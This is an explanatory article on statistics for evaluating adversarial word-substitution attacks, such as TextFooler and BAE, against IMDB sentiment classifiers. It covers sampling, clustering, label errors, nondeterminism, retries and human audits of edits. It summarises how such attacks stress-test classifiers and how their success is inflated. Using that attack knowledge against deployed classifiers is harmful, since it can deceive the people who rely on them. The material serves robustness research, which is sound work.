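In the Hugging Face forum thread *TensorFlow Getting Started Demo model outputs the same label for all examples*, NickWilk37 reported a classifier that gave the same label to glowing and damning reviews. The training script had never shuffled the data, and shuffling it solved the problem. A failure to shuffle is harder to notice in an attack evaluation. According to TextAttack's *Attacker API Reference*, the library starts at the first text and shuffles only if the user asks it to, so a default run on a copy sorted by label attacks reviews with only one label.

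Suppose an attack succeeds on 70% of positive reviews and 50% of negative ones, perhaps because clumsy wording pushes the classifier towards "negative". The true ASR is about 60%, but a sample of 900 positive reviews would give about 70%, with an interval of 67% to 73%. A larger sample from the same end of the file would narrow the interval, but the estimate would stay near 70%.

Some versions of the dataset avoid this. TensorFlow Datasets shuffles the reviews when it prepares its files, as a build log on Jovian shows, and the code in JAX AI Stack's *Text classification with a transformer language model using JAX* shuffles both the training and test sets. But in the forum thread *IMDB returns only sentiment of 1*, a torchtext user at first saw only one label even with shuffling turned on. The safest check is to count the labels in the sample before attacking it.

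### Reviews of the same film

Even with balanced labels, 30 reviews of one film give less information than 30 reviews of different films. Reviews of the same film mention the same characters and plot and often share an opinion, so an attack that succeeds on one is more likely to succeed on the others. The Wald and Wilson intervals don't account for this, so they are too narrow.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard error that allows for such groups, or clusters. Miller writes about question sets for language models, but the formula also works for attacked reviews:

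SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ is 1 if the attack succeeds on review i and 0 if it fails, and s̄ is the ASR. The sum covers every ordered pair of different reviews of the same film. If the attack tends to succeed or fail on a film's reviews together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows.

For yes/no outcomes there is a shorter version. If the attack breaks k of a film's m attacked reviews, then

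SE_clustered = √[Σ(k − m × ASR)²]/n, summed over films

Take four films with five attacked reviews each, of which the attack breaks 5, 4, 2 and 1. The ASR is 12/20, or 60%, so the expected number for each film is 3. The differences are 2, 1, −1 and −2, their squares add up to 10, and the clustered standard error is √10/20, or 15.8 points. The ordinary formula gives 11.0. (A real evaluation needs far more than four films, because a handful says little about how much films vary.)

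To compare two attacks, Miller applies the same standard error formula to the differences between their outcomes. For each film, k becomes the number of reviews that only A breaks minus the number that only B breaks, and the overall difference D replaces the ASR. If a film's reviews are easy for both attacks to break, that shared effect cancels in the subtraction, so clustering often matters less in a paired comparison. Dividing D by the standard error gives a z statistic to use in place of McNemar's.

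To use these formulas, you need to know which film each review is about. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "imdb"* lists only two fields, the text and the label. The original download includes a list of web addresses that identify the films, and textacy reads the film identifiers from it.

### The design effect

When planning a sample, the evaluator can estimate the loss from clustering in advance. If every film contributes m reviews, clustering multiplies the variance by the design effect:

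1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two reviews of the same film. It is 0 if the film makes no difference, and 1 if the attack always succeeds on all of a film's reviews or fails on all of them. The formula comes from the variance of the sum of m outcomes, each with variance v. That variance is mv plus ρv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, or mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

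If ρ is 0.05 and each film has a block of 30 reviews, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45, so 1,000 reviews give the same precision as 1,000/2.45, or about 408, independent ones. The margin of error on a rate near 50% grows from 3.1 to 4.9 points.

A random sample of 1,000 is 4% of the test set. Even if every film had 30 test reviews, each sampled review would share its film with only 29 × 0.04 = 1.16 others in the sample on average. Substituting 1.16 for m − 1 gives a design effect of 1.06, so the sample is worth about 945 independent reviews, a loss of just over 5%.

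| Assumed ρ | Worth of 1,000 reviews in blocks of 30 | Worth of 1,000 random reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 775 | 989 |
| 0.05 | 408 | 945 |
| 0.20 | 147 | 812 |

Blocks of 30 are the worst case. Most runs in a sorted file will be shorter because a film's positive and negative reviews are in separate folders. With runs of 12 and ρ = 0.05, 1,000 reviews would provide about as much information as 645 independent ones.

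The value of 0.05 is an assumption, and other benchmarks have much stronger clustering. Miller found that the clustered standard error was 1.10 times the ordinary one on RACE-H, a set of reading questions, 1.88 times on MGSM, which repeats each maths question in ten languages, and 3.05 times on DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage. Squaring these ratios gives the design effects, which imply correlations of roughly 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Reviews of one film by different people probably have less in common than questions about one passage, but an evaluator can check by calculating the same ratio from a pilot run with several reviews per film.

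### These 25,000 reviews or film reviews in general

Attacking all 25,000 test reviews gives the exact accuracy drop for that test set, apart from any randomness in the attack or the classifier. That drop is only an estimate of the drop on other film reviews.

If the claim is only about the test set itself, the evaluator can multiply the standard error by the finite-population correction, √(1 − n/N), where n is the number of reviews sampled and N is 25,000, the size of the set. The correction accounts for the share of the set already sampled. It doesn't apply to claims about film reviews in general. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as draws from an infinite population, so the formulas in that paper don't include it.

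The table gives the margins for an accuracy drop near 50 points, measured on a random sample. The last column assumes 30 reviews per film and ρ = 0.05.

| Reviews sampled | Margin for these 25,000 reviews | Margin for reviews in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 points | 3.2 points |
| 5,000 | 1.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 25,000 | 0 | 1.0 point |

Clustering doesn't affect the middle column, because the list of reviews is fixed and only the draw from it is random. For the general claim, it limits how much a larger sample can reduce the margin. Attacking 25 times as many reviews would cut the margin to a fifth if the reviews were independent, but here it falls only to about a third, because the extra reviews are mostly of films already in the sample.

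Researchers who call one attack better than another nearly always mean that it is better in general, so they should leave the correction out. Their claim still has limits, because the sample can represent only strongly positive or negative reviews of the kind that IMDB users write.

### Balancing, filtering and recording the sample

Stratifying means dividing the reviews into groups and drawing a set number at random from each. Drawing 500 positive and 500 negative reviews guarantees a balanced sample, whereas a simple random draw of 1,000 would usually have between 470 and 530 positive ones. The gain in precision is small. If the true rates for the two labels are 70% and 50%, 1,000 stratified reviews give about the same precision as 1,040 unstratified ones. The main benefit is having enough reviews with each label to report their results separately.

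Stratifying by length can help more if length strongly affects the outcome, since a long review gives a search attack more words to try. If the success rates in the four quarters of the dataset, from shortest to longest, are 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, then 1,000 reviews drawn equally from each quarter give about the same precision as 1,260 drawn at random from the whole dataset. To get the narrower interval, the evaluator calculates p̂(1 − p̂) within each quarter and uses the average of the four values in the Wald formula. The ordinary formula would give a slightly wider interval than necessary, which is harmless.

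Filtering out long reviews saves queries but changes what is measured. In the same example, dropping the longest quarter lowers the true ASR from 60% to 50%. The write-up should therefore state the length limit and say that the result applies to reviews below it.

Cutting reviews short can loosen the limit on how much of the text an attack may change. *Sentiment Analysis and the Dataset*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, cuts each review at 500 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a classifier reads only the first 500 words of a 1,000-word review, an attack that may change 20% of the whole review can make all 200 changes in those 500 words, which is 40% of what the classifier reads. The evaluator should cut the text first and apply the limit to what remains.

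Publishing the list of sampled reviews lets other researchers run their attacks on the same reviews and use a paired test. Fixing the list before the run also prevents the evaluator from redrawing the sample until the result looks good. A random seed alone is not enough, because the same seed picks different reviews if a copy of the dataset lists them in a different order. The original file names work well as identifiers; "test/pos/200_8.txt" is positive test review number 200, with a rating of 8. For a copy without file names, the evaluator can publish a hash of each text, a short code calculated from its contents.

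Comparing hashes also finds exact duplicates. Duplicates within the test set barely affect a random sample of 1,000. If the test set contained 100 pairs of identical reviews, the chance of drawing both members of any given pair would be about 0.16%, so most samples would contain no complete pair. Duplicates between the training and test sets matter more, because the classifier was trained on those reviews and their labels. Using different films in the two sets makes such duplicates less likely, but a user can post the same text under two films. The evaluator should remove any test review that also appears in the training set.

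### Wrong labels

IMDB's labels come from the reviewers' star ratings, which don't always match what they wrote. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a classifier's predicted probabilities to flag 1,310 test reviews with suspicious labels, then asked five paid readers to check each one. For 725 reviews, or 2.9% of the test set, fewer than three readers agreed with the original label. A majority chose the opposite label for 173 of these, and the readers reached no agreement on the other 552.

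The true share is probably higher, because nobody checked the 23,690 reviews that the method did not flag. When experts checked a sample of unflagged pictures in ImageNet, an image benchmark, they found errors in 16%, which raised the benchmark's estimated error rate from 6% to nearly 20%.

A random sample of 1,000 IMDB reviews would include about seven for which most readers would choose the opposite of the dataset's label. If the classifier predicts the label readers would choose, its answer counts as wrong and the attack skips the review. This lowers clean accuracy but has little effect on the attack success rate. Reviews for which the classifier predicts the dataset's wrong label are the problem, because the attack then counts as successful when it changes the prediction to the one readers would give.

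Suppose there are three such reviews among 900 attacked ones, and the attack breaks all three. If it breaks 60% of the rest, the measured ASR is 60.1%. That error of 0.1 points is small compared with a margin of 3 points, and it largely cancels out when two attacks run on the same reviews. But if a strong defence held on every other review, those three would give an ASR of 0.3% with no real failures.

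Wrong labels can also distort a close comparison between classifiers. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 image classifiers using only the mislabelled ImageNet pictures for which human checkers had agreed on a correction. The classifier that ranked first by the original labels ranked 29th by the corrected ones, and the one that had ranked last moved to first. Rankings over the whole test set hardly changed, so this matters mainly when two classifiers have nearly the same accuracy. Maas and colleagues point out that a gain of 0.1 percentage points on IMDB is 25 reviews. That is far fewer than the 725 reviews with doubtful labels.

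Northcutt and colleagues provide index files that match their corrections to the reviews, so an evaluator can repeat the analysis without the 725 doubtful reviews and report both results. It would be a mistake to remove other reviews by hand after seeing which attacks succeeded, because the evaluator's hopes could influence which labels look wrong.

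## Randomness in the attack, the classifier and its training

The tests so far treat each attack's success or failure on a review as fixed. If attack A breaks significantly more reviews than attack B, the test supports a claim about other reviews of the same kind, attacked in the same way on the same trained classifier. Running the attacks again or retraining the classifier could give a different result.

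How far the claim extends depends on whether chance affects each text separately or all of them at once. An attack that picks words at random makes new picks for every review, so good and bad luck largely cancel over 900 reviews, and the ordinary confidence interval already allows for what remains. But the classifier is trained only once, so if training happens to produce a fragile one, the results on all 900 reviews are affected, and adding more reviews won't average that out.

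| Source of chance | Acts on | Does an interval from one run allow for it? | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack's random choices | Each text separately | Yes | Run the attack again with another random seed, the number that starts its sequence of random choices |
| The classifier's answers to identical input | Mostly each text separately | Yes, but retries can turn it into false successes | Submit the same text again |
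| The classifier's training | All texts at once | No | Train the classifier again |

### How often language models change their labels

A BERT classifier is close to deterministic, but a language model that writes out its answer is less predictable. Its temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses each word. At temperature 0 it always chooses the most likely one, but its answers can still change. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, traces this to rounding. A server processes many requests together, and the mix of requests affects the last digits of its calculations. If two words are almost equally likely, these small differences can change which one the model chooses, and with it the rest of the answer.

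Rane put 3,380 maths, knowledge and programming questions to a small open model at temperature 0, then repeated the run after restarting the server or reordering the questions. Other 2026 papers repeated different tasks. *The Coin Flip Judge?* used two older OpenAI models as judges. *Agent Skills in the Wild* had a model classify 200 add-ons for AI agents, and *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* had a model label scientific questions. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* asked GPT-5.4 twice which of 1,131 records to keep for a literature review. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, models analysed the same data several times and gave yes-or-no conclusions.

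| Source | Conditions | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rane | Temperature 0, server restarted | 1.4% |
| Rane | Temperature 0, questions reordered | 1.7% |
| *The Coin Flip Judge?* | Temperature 0, two models | 2.8% and 7.9% |
| *The Coin Flip Judge?* | Temperature 1, same models | 13.3% and 13.9% |
| *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* | Temperature 0 | 3.3% to 6.7% |
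| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | Temperature 0 | 5.5% |
| *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* | GPT-5.4, same procedure twice | 8.3% |
| *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* | Opus, Sol and Terra | 12%, 15% and 20% |

None of these tasks is sentiment classification, and the rate depends heavily on the task. In Rane's tests, supposedly harmless changes to the server settings flipped at most 0.41% of results on short knowledge questions but 4.5% to 6.5% on long maths problems, where one changed word has more chances to affect the answer. The rate for one-word sentiment labels is probably nearer the low end. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) ran seven open models ten times each at temperature 1 and found some much steadier than others.

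An evaluator therefore has to measure the rate on the classifier and reviews in question. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) used a suitable design, in which 12 language models labelled 10,000 IMDB reviews twice at each of three temperatures.

Similar accuracy across runs doesn't show that the labels are stable, because changes in opposite directions cancel. *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025) ran five models five times at temperature 0 and calls their performance stable because no score's standard deviation exceeded 0.8 points. GPT-5.4's totals in the literature review were also close, yet 94 individual labels changed. Accuracy can vary too. An early study, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024), found that it varied by up to 15% across ten runs of models configured to be deterministic.

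Someone who runs an open model on their own hardware can remove this noise. Rane switched to calculation routines whose rounding doesn't depend on the other requests, and the model then gave the same answers, word for word, after every restart and reordering. It ran about 4% slower. Users of a commercial service usually can't make this change.

### How retries turn noise into success

Suppose a classifier gives a wrong answer 2% of the time, independently on each query, whatever the text. An "attack" that submits the same unedited review up to 100 times and stops at the first error will succeed with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. At Hu and colleagues' error rate of 0.17% on unchanged questions, the same attack would succeed on 16% of texts within 100 queries and on 82% within 1,000. TextFooler averaged more than 1,000 queries per IMDB review.

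Allowing a second try can visibly raise a success rate. In the literature review, each of two GPT-5.4 runs kept about 83% of the 316 records that belonged in the review. Counting a record as kept if either run kept it raises the figure to 87%.

The 87% for 100 tries is correct only if every text is equally likely to produce an error. As with the jailbreak prompts, the success rate is lower when a few texts produce most of the errors. If a tenth of the texts produce all of them, 100 tries succeed on at most 10% of texts. Real models seem closer to this concentrated case. Rane found that 70% of the flips came from the tenth of questions on which the model's choice between words was closest. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4.1-mini at temperature 0 changed its answer on only 7 of the 29 questions, but the flip rate on one of them reached 50%.

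This is less reassuring for a search attack than for plain repetition. The attack keeps the edits that lower the classifier's confidence, so it moves a review towards the point where the labels are almost equally likely and noise is greatest. It then submits many slightly different versions near that point and stops at the first wrong answer. The edits may account for most of the change in the classifier's output, but the recorded success can still overstate how often the final text is misclassified.

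### Separating real breaks from flukes

The most direct check is to resubmit the text that the attack found. The evaluator might submit it five more times and count a success only if at least three of the new answers are wrong. The answer that ended the search doesn't count, because the search stopped there only because that answer was wrong. A text that produces errors 2% of the time would pass this check less than once in 10,000 times. One that produces errors 40% of the time would pass about 32% of the time, so the check is much weaker for borderline texts. It is even weaker if the attack can keep searching after a failed check and submit another version. Allowing only one check per review prevents this.

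Reporting the share of resubmissions that the classifier gets wrong avoids the need for a cut-off. This share estimates how likely the edited review is to be misclassified in a single submission, which is what matters to an attacker who can post it only once.

A second check is to submit each unedited review as many times as the attack's query budget allows, and count it as broken if any answer is wrong. This gives the success rate from noise and retries alone, whereas the random-edit control also includes the effect of editing. McNemar's test can then compare the attack with repetition. Repetition can't replace resubmission, because unedited reviews are further from the borderline than edited ones and so may understate the attack's lucky successes.

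The third check is to compare two runs of the same classifier. In GPT-5.4's two runs on the literature review, the first kept 39 records that the second dropped, and the second kept 55 that the first dropped. McNemar's z is therefore 16/√94 = 1.65, and p is about 0.10. The test shows no clear difference between the runs, as it should when the procedure is the same. The 94 discordant pairs still matter for planning, because if two classifiers disagree on 8.3% of 900 texts through noise alone, the minimum detectable difference between them is at least 2.7 percentage points.

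The disagreement rate measures how many labels change between runs, which the significance test does not. *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (2026) ran each model three times on 428 reports and planned to compare the runs with Cochran's Q and to count the reports that got the same label every time. Q compares only the totals, so its p-value can be high even when many labels change.

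A single comparison of a classifier with itself can also mislead. Pairs of Rane's three identical restarts differed on 25 to 62 of the 3,380 results. When Rane used the pair that differed least to set the normal level of noise, the third run failed the check although nothing had changed. Rane recommends at least three runs.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, runs such a null test on a larger scale. The paper measures whether further training shifts a model's tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. Before comparing different versions, Kaplan had each of 40 setups answer every question twice and analysed the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases on one group of questions, which is the number expected by chance, in 1 case on a second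 group and in none on a third. If far more than 5% had excluded zero, the intervals would have been too narrow.

Two samples from the same setup typically differed by about 3 points on the first group, so a change of that size between two versions would be little evidence of a real difference. Kaplan also found that the same model's results varied by up to about 3 points between servers. Server differences, like randomness in training, affect all the answers at once, and a null test on one server would miss them. The equivalent for an attack is to run it twice on the same classifier and texts, and to alternate the conditions being compared so that both run on the same server.

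### Averaging several runs

Suppose an evaluator runs a randomised attack five times on the same 200 texts. The 1,000 outcomes are not independent, because the attack will tend to succeed on an easy text in all five runs. Treating them as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow, and Miller warns against it.

The variance of the average ASR has two parts. Write pᵢ for the probability that the attack breaks text i on a single run, n for the number of texts and K for the number of runs. Then

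variance of the ASR = (V_between + V_within/K)/n

V_between is the variance of pᵢ across texts. V_within is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variation between runs on the same text. More runs per text reduce only the V_within term, while more texts reduce both terms.

Suppose the attack succeeds 90% of the time on half the texts and 30% of the time on the other half. The true ASR is 60%, and each group's rate is 30 points from it, so V_between is 0.3² = 0.09. V_within is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.15. They add up to 0.24, which equals 0.6 × 0.4, the variance in the Wald formula. An interval from a single run therefore already accounts for both variances.

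| Design | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 200 texts, one run | 3.5 points | 6.8 points |
| 200 texts, five runs | 2.4 points | 4.8 points |
| 200 texts, unlimited runs | 2.1 points | 4.2 points |
| 1,000 texts, one run | 1.5 points | 3.0 points |

The five runs on 200 texts give about as much precision as 400 separate texts. An evaluator who counted them as 1,000 observations would report the last margin instead of the second. IMDB has plenty of new reviews, so using the same queries on those would give more precision than repeating runs.

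The evaluator can calculate the standard error without knowing the two parts, by averaging the outcomes within each text, which gives 200 values between 0 and 1, and dividing their standard deviation by √200. To compare two attacks, the evaluator subtracts one attack's average from the other's for each text and divides the standard deviation of the 200 differences by √200. McNemar's test no longer applies to these fractions. The paired bootstrap works if it resamples whole texts with all their runs, and Chandrahas includes a function for this in the evalci library.

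Counting a text as broken if any of the five runs breaks it, instead of averaging the runs, would raise the ASR in the example from 60% to 92%. The higher figure is for an attack with five times the query budget.

The opposite mistake is to look only at the spread between runs. In the example, the ASR on the same 200 texts would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Dividing by √5 gives 1.2 points, half the correct standard error, because this calculation ignores the variation that comes from sampling the texts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises published benchmarks for this mistake and gives an extreme case. If two deterministic models get 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions right, repeated runs show no variation, yet a different 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

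Wang separated the variation between runs from the variation in question difficulty for many pairs of language models. In paired comparisons, the variation between runs was typically larger, since pairing cancels much of the variation in difficulty. Averaging several answers per question can therefore make much smaller differences detectable. On a programming test of 164 questions, Wang estimates that a paired comparison needs a difference of about 8 points to reach significance with one answer per question, and 2 to 4 points with averaging. These results come from language models answering questions. Averaging would not help with a deterministic attack on a BERT classifier, because repeating the attack gives the same result each time.

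Miller advises against lowering a language model's temperature to reduce noise. Suppose the texts' probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. V_between is then 1/12 and V_within is 1/6. If temperature 0 turns every probability above 50% into 100% and the rest into 0%, V_within falls to zero but V_between rises to 1/4. The total for a single run is the same as before, and averaging repeated runs can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the rate being measured. If people will use the classifier at temperature 0.7, the evaluator should attack it at 0.7.

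### A defence that is random by design

Some defences deliberately add randomness. *Using Random Perturbations to Mitigate Adversarial Attacks on Sentiment Analysis Models* (Swenor and Kalita, 2022) describes a defence that makes several copies of each sentence in a review, then corrects, replaces or deletes random words in each copy. It classifies all the copies and takes a majority vote. Swenor and Kalita tested this defence and a faster version on IMDB reviews edited by seven attacks, with 77 reviews for one attack and 100 for each of the others. They ran each test five times, and the standard deviations ranged from 1.2 to 4.7 points.

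Against TextFooler's edits, the first version raised accuracy from 1% to an average of 83.2%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Swenor and Kalita conclude that the defended classifier did significantly better than the original accuracy of 80%. A t-test of the average against a fixed 80% gives p of about 0.045 if the five runs are the only source of chance, but the choice of reviews is another source, and all five runs used the same 100. Multiplying the squared standard deviation by 100 gives a V_within of about 0.06, which leaves about 0.08 for V_between. The standard error of the average is then 3.0 points, so the 3.2-point gain could easily be due to chance.

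The rise from 1% to 83% is far too large to be chance, but the edits came from attacks on a classifier without the defence. An attack on the defended classifier itself would sometimes stop at a text that was misclassified only because of the defence's randomness, so it would be essential to resubmit the texts it finds.

### Training the classifier or the attack again

The formula with V_within doesn't work for training seeds. It divides by n because random variation on one text is independent of that on another, and Wang points out that this fails when a single seed affects every answer. If the true ASR varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, then with 900 texts and an ASR of 60%, sampling the texts adds 1.6 points, for a total standard error of √(3² + 1.6²) = 3.4 points. Attacking more texts reduces only the 1.6 points, so even using all the IMDB test reviews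 would leave the total at 3 points or more.

This matters most for claims about a training method, such as a defence that retrains the classifier. A significant McNemar's test between one defended and one undefended classifier shows that those two classifiers differ, but two classifiers trained the same way can differ too. Wang compared language models that differed only in their training seed. On one benchmark, significant differences between them were more common than chance in the choice of questions would produce, and on another they were less common.

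A simple way to include both kinds of luck is to work in rounds. In each round, the evaluator trains both classifiers again, draws a new random sample of reviews and attacks both classifiers on that sample. Suppose the defence lowers the ASR by 2, 5, 7, 10 and 11 points in five rounds. The average is 7.0 points and the standard deviation 3.7, so the standard error is 3.7/√5 = 1.6 points. Five values estimate the spread only roughly, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, and the interval runs from 2.4 to 11.6 points. With three rounds, the multiplier would be 4.30.

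Repeated training sometimes shows little variation. Kaplan trained one model on harmful advice twice, with different seeds, and a measure of good behaviour fell by 12.1 points in one run and 12.4 in the other. Two runs can't rule out occasional large differences, but if the results varied wildly each time, the gap between these two would have been larger.

Some attacks also need training. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) trained a paraphrasing language model to mislead a particular sentiment classifier, rewarding it when it succeeded. At test time the model wrote 48 paraphrases of each text, and the attack succeeded if at least one changed the classifier's label and passed the filters for meaning and grammar. The test sets contained 359 short film reviews and 159 fragments of financial news.

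For each setting, Roth and colleagues trained the attack from three seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data. With the most successful way of generating paraphrases, this version broke 85.5% of the film reviews, compared with 14.5% for the untrained paraphraser. Every improvement over the untrained model was significant at p < 0.01 in a bootstrap test, which few text-attack papers report. (Their table gives best results of 85.5% and 88.1% on the two datasets, but the text gives 61.9% and 82.0%.)

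A bootstrap test of this kind normally resamples the test texts, so it supports the claim that the chosen attack beats the untrained paraphraser on similar texts. Choosing the attack on validation data keeps selection bias out of the test result, but that result is for the best of three training runs, and Roth and colleagues report substantial variation across seeds. If success rates varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of three runs would be about 8 points above the average.

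The same caution applies to their comparison with other attacks. On the film reviews, the chosen version reached 85.5% with 48 queries per text, while TextFooler reached 67.7% with an average of 52. That is 307 reviews against 243, and McNemar's p-value would be about one in a million even with the smallest possible overlap. Chance in which reviews were sampled can't explain the gap, but the test doesn't show what a fourth training run would have achieved.

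Reporting the best of three trainings is defensible if an attacker could also train three times and keep the best result. The attack then includes all three trainings and the choice among them, so measuring its variation would mean repeating that whole procedure several times. The average is a better guide for someone who will train only once. Roth and colleagues reported averages over three seeds in a later experiment on classifying questions by type. Their attack succeeded on 95.8% of texts against a BERT classifier, compared with 91.2% for the strongest search attack they tried.

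## Successful attacks that changed what the review says

An attack success rate (ASR) is measured against the original review's label, even if the edit changed the review's sentiment and made that label wrong. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks, gives an example in which an attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic". The classifier switched its label from negative to positive and was right both times, but the attack counted as a success.

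A larger sample does not remove this error. If 40% of an attack's successful edits, or flips, changed the review's sentiment, an ASR of 81.5% is about 33 points too high, whether the evaluator attacked 157 reviews or 15,700. People have to read a sample of the flips to find the error.

Searching for edits that change the classifier's label makes the problem worse, because a good classifier is most likely to change its label when the sentiment has changed. A perfect classifier would change its label only then, so an attack could have a high ASR without causing a single error. The audit therefore has to cover successful edits, since a sample of all edited texts would overstate how often the successful ones keep the original sentiment. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports human ratings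 of both successful and failed edits. For two of the attacks tested, 97% and 98% of the failed edits kept the original sentiment, compared with 82% and 86% of the successful ones.

### What human readers found

Asthana and colleagues ran twelve attacks on three classifiers. For each combination of attack, classifier and dataset, they drew 30 successful edits at random, or 15 for the longer IMDB reviews. Five paid workers scored the sentiment of each edited text from 1 to 5, and the text counted as keeping its label if the median score was on the original side of 3. 51% of the sentiment texts kept their label (52.4% on IMDB), compared with 81% of the toxic comments.

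Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues found much higher rates for automatic attacks. They ran four attacks on 170 IMDB reviews and had 43 crowd workers edit the same reviews one word at a time while watching how RoBERTa's prediction changed. An average of 3.55 other people then rated the sentiment of each resulting text. Among the reviews where the prediction flipped, the automatic attacks kept the original sentiment in 82% to 93%, and the crowd workers in 58%, although the workers had been told to preserve the meaning.

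In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested nine word-replacement attacks with 378 participants. Each participant labelled five edited and five unedited texts, in random order, as positive or negative. They gave the original label to 71.9% of the edited texts and 88.8% of the unedited ones. Four of the attacks also appear in the study by Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues.

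| Attack | Sentiment kept, full IMDB reviews (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues) | Sentiment kept, texts of up to 50 words (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 93% | 85.9% |
| Faster genetic attack | 86% | 84.2% |
| Particle swarm | 82% | 63.5% |
| BAE | 82% | 55.4% |

Text length probably explains part of the difference between the columns, since a long review still has many unedited sentences that express the opinion. How the attack chooses replacements also matters. TextFooler starts from a list of near-synonyms, while BAE uses a language model to propose words that fit the gap, and "brilliant" and "terrible" often fit the same gap.

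Raters' mistakes probably explain part of the low figure in *TCAB*. Its twelve attacks include DeepWordBug, which only misspells words and should rarely reverse a review's sentiment. Yet even the attack that preserved labels best reached only 73.9% across all six datasets. Without a matching figure for unedited texts, a reader can't separate the raters' mistakes from label changes caused by the attacks.

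The scoring rules also differ. Asthana and colleagues counted a median score of 3 as a changed label, while Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues left out 80 texts with an average score of exactly 3. If all 80 were flips, counting them as changed would lower the overall share that kept its sentiment from about 82% to about 70%. The gap between the two studies would still be wide.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also asked whether each text looked computer-altered. Participants said yes for 60.3% of the edited texts and 21.4% of the unedited ones. This matters mainly when a moderator, not just software, reads the reviews. Texts with more changed words looked more suspicious, but they were no more likely to have lost their original sentiment. Limiting the number of edits is therefore a poor way to preserve sentiment, and even one antonym can reverse a short review.

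### Stricter filters

The studies above tested whether edits preserved the sentiment. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, also required edits to preserve the rest of the meaning and add no grammatical errors. They showed people the original and edited texts together and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and those of an older genetic attack 2.70, both below their proposed minimum of 4.

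They then tightened TextFooler's filters until people agreed, on average, that its edits preserved the meaning. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9 and between the original and edited sentences to 0.98, and used a grammar checker to reject any edit that introduced an error.

| Dataset, attacks on BERT | TextFooler's ASR | ASR with strict filters |
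|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The limit on word similarity reduced the attack success rate the most. Without it, the rate on IMDB went back up to 87.1%, compared with 45.0% without the sentence filter and 15.0% without the grammar checker.

The 13.9% understates how often TextFooler fools BERT with the sentiment intact. A filter strict enough to exclude most bad edits also excludes many harmless ones, and an edit can change the meaning but not the sentiment. Multiplying the 85.0% by the 93% that Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues found for TextFooler gives about 79%, although they attacked a different classifier. BERT was therefore fairly robust to synonym attacks that had to preserve the full meaning, but much less robust to those that only had to preserve the sentiment.

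Morris and colleagues also ran the genetic search and TextFooler's search under the same filters. On short film reviews, the genetic search had the higher success rate, with 95.0% against 91.1% under loose filters and 12.0% against 10.6% under strict ones. TextFooler's published lead had come from its looser filters.

### Newer attacks

These figures cover attacks published up to 2021. For newer ones, Guo and colleagues compared their LBA with four other attacks that receive the classifier's label but not its confidence. All five start from the same random edits that flip the label, then try to bring the text closer to the original, so their success rates are identical. Against BERT on IMDB, with at most 400 queries per review, that rate was 87.3%.

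Guo and colleagues then had the language model GPT-4o label the flips. It gave the original label to 61.0% of those from HLA, the oldest of the five attacks, and 91.9% of those from LBA. Multiplying each share by the attack's ASR gives valid success rates of about 53% for HLA and 80% for LBA, a large difference that the ASR alone does not show. On short film reviews, GPT-4o gave the original label to only 66.2% of LBA's flips.

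Ten volunteers who labelled flips from 50 reviews per dataset gave similar results, although these flips came from runs with a larger query budget. They assigned the original label to between 64.4% and 90.6% of the flips on IMDB and between 62.8% and 70.4% on short film reviews, depending on the attack. LBA had the highest share on both datasets, but its 2.0-point lead over the next attack on IMDB equals one review in 50 and could easily be chance.

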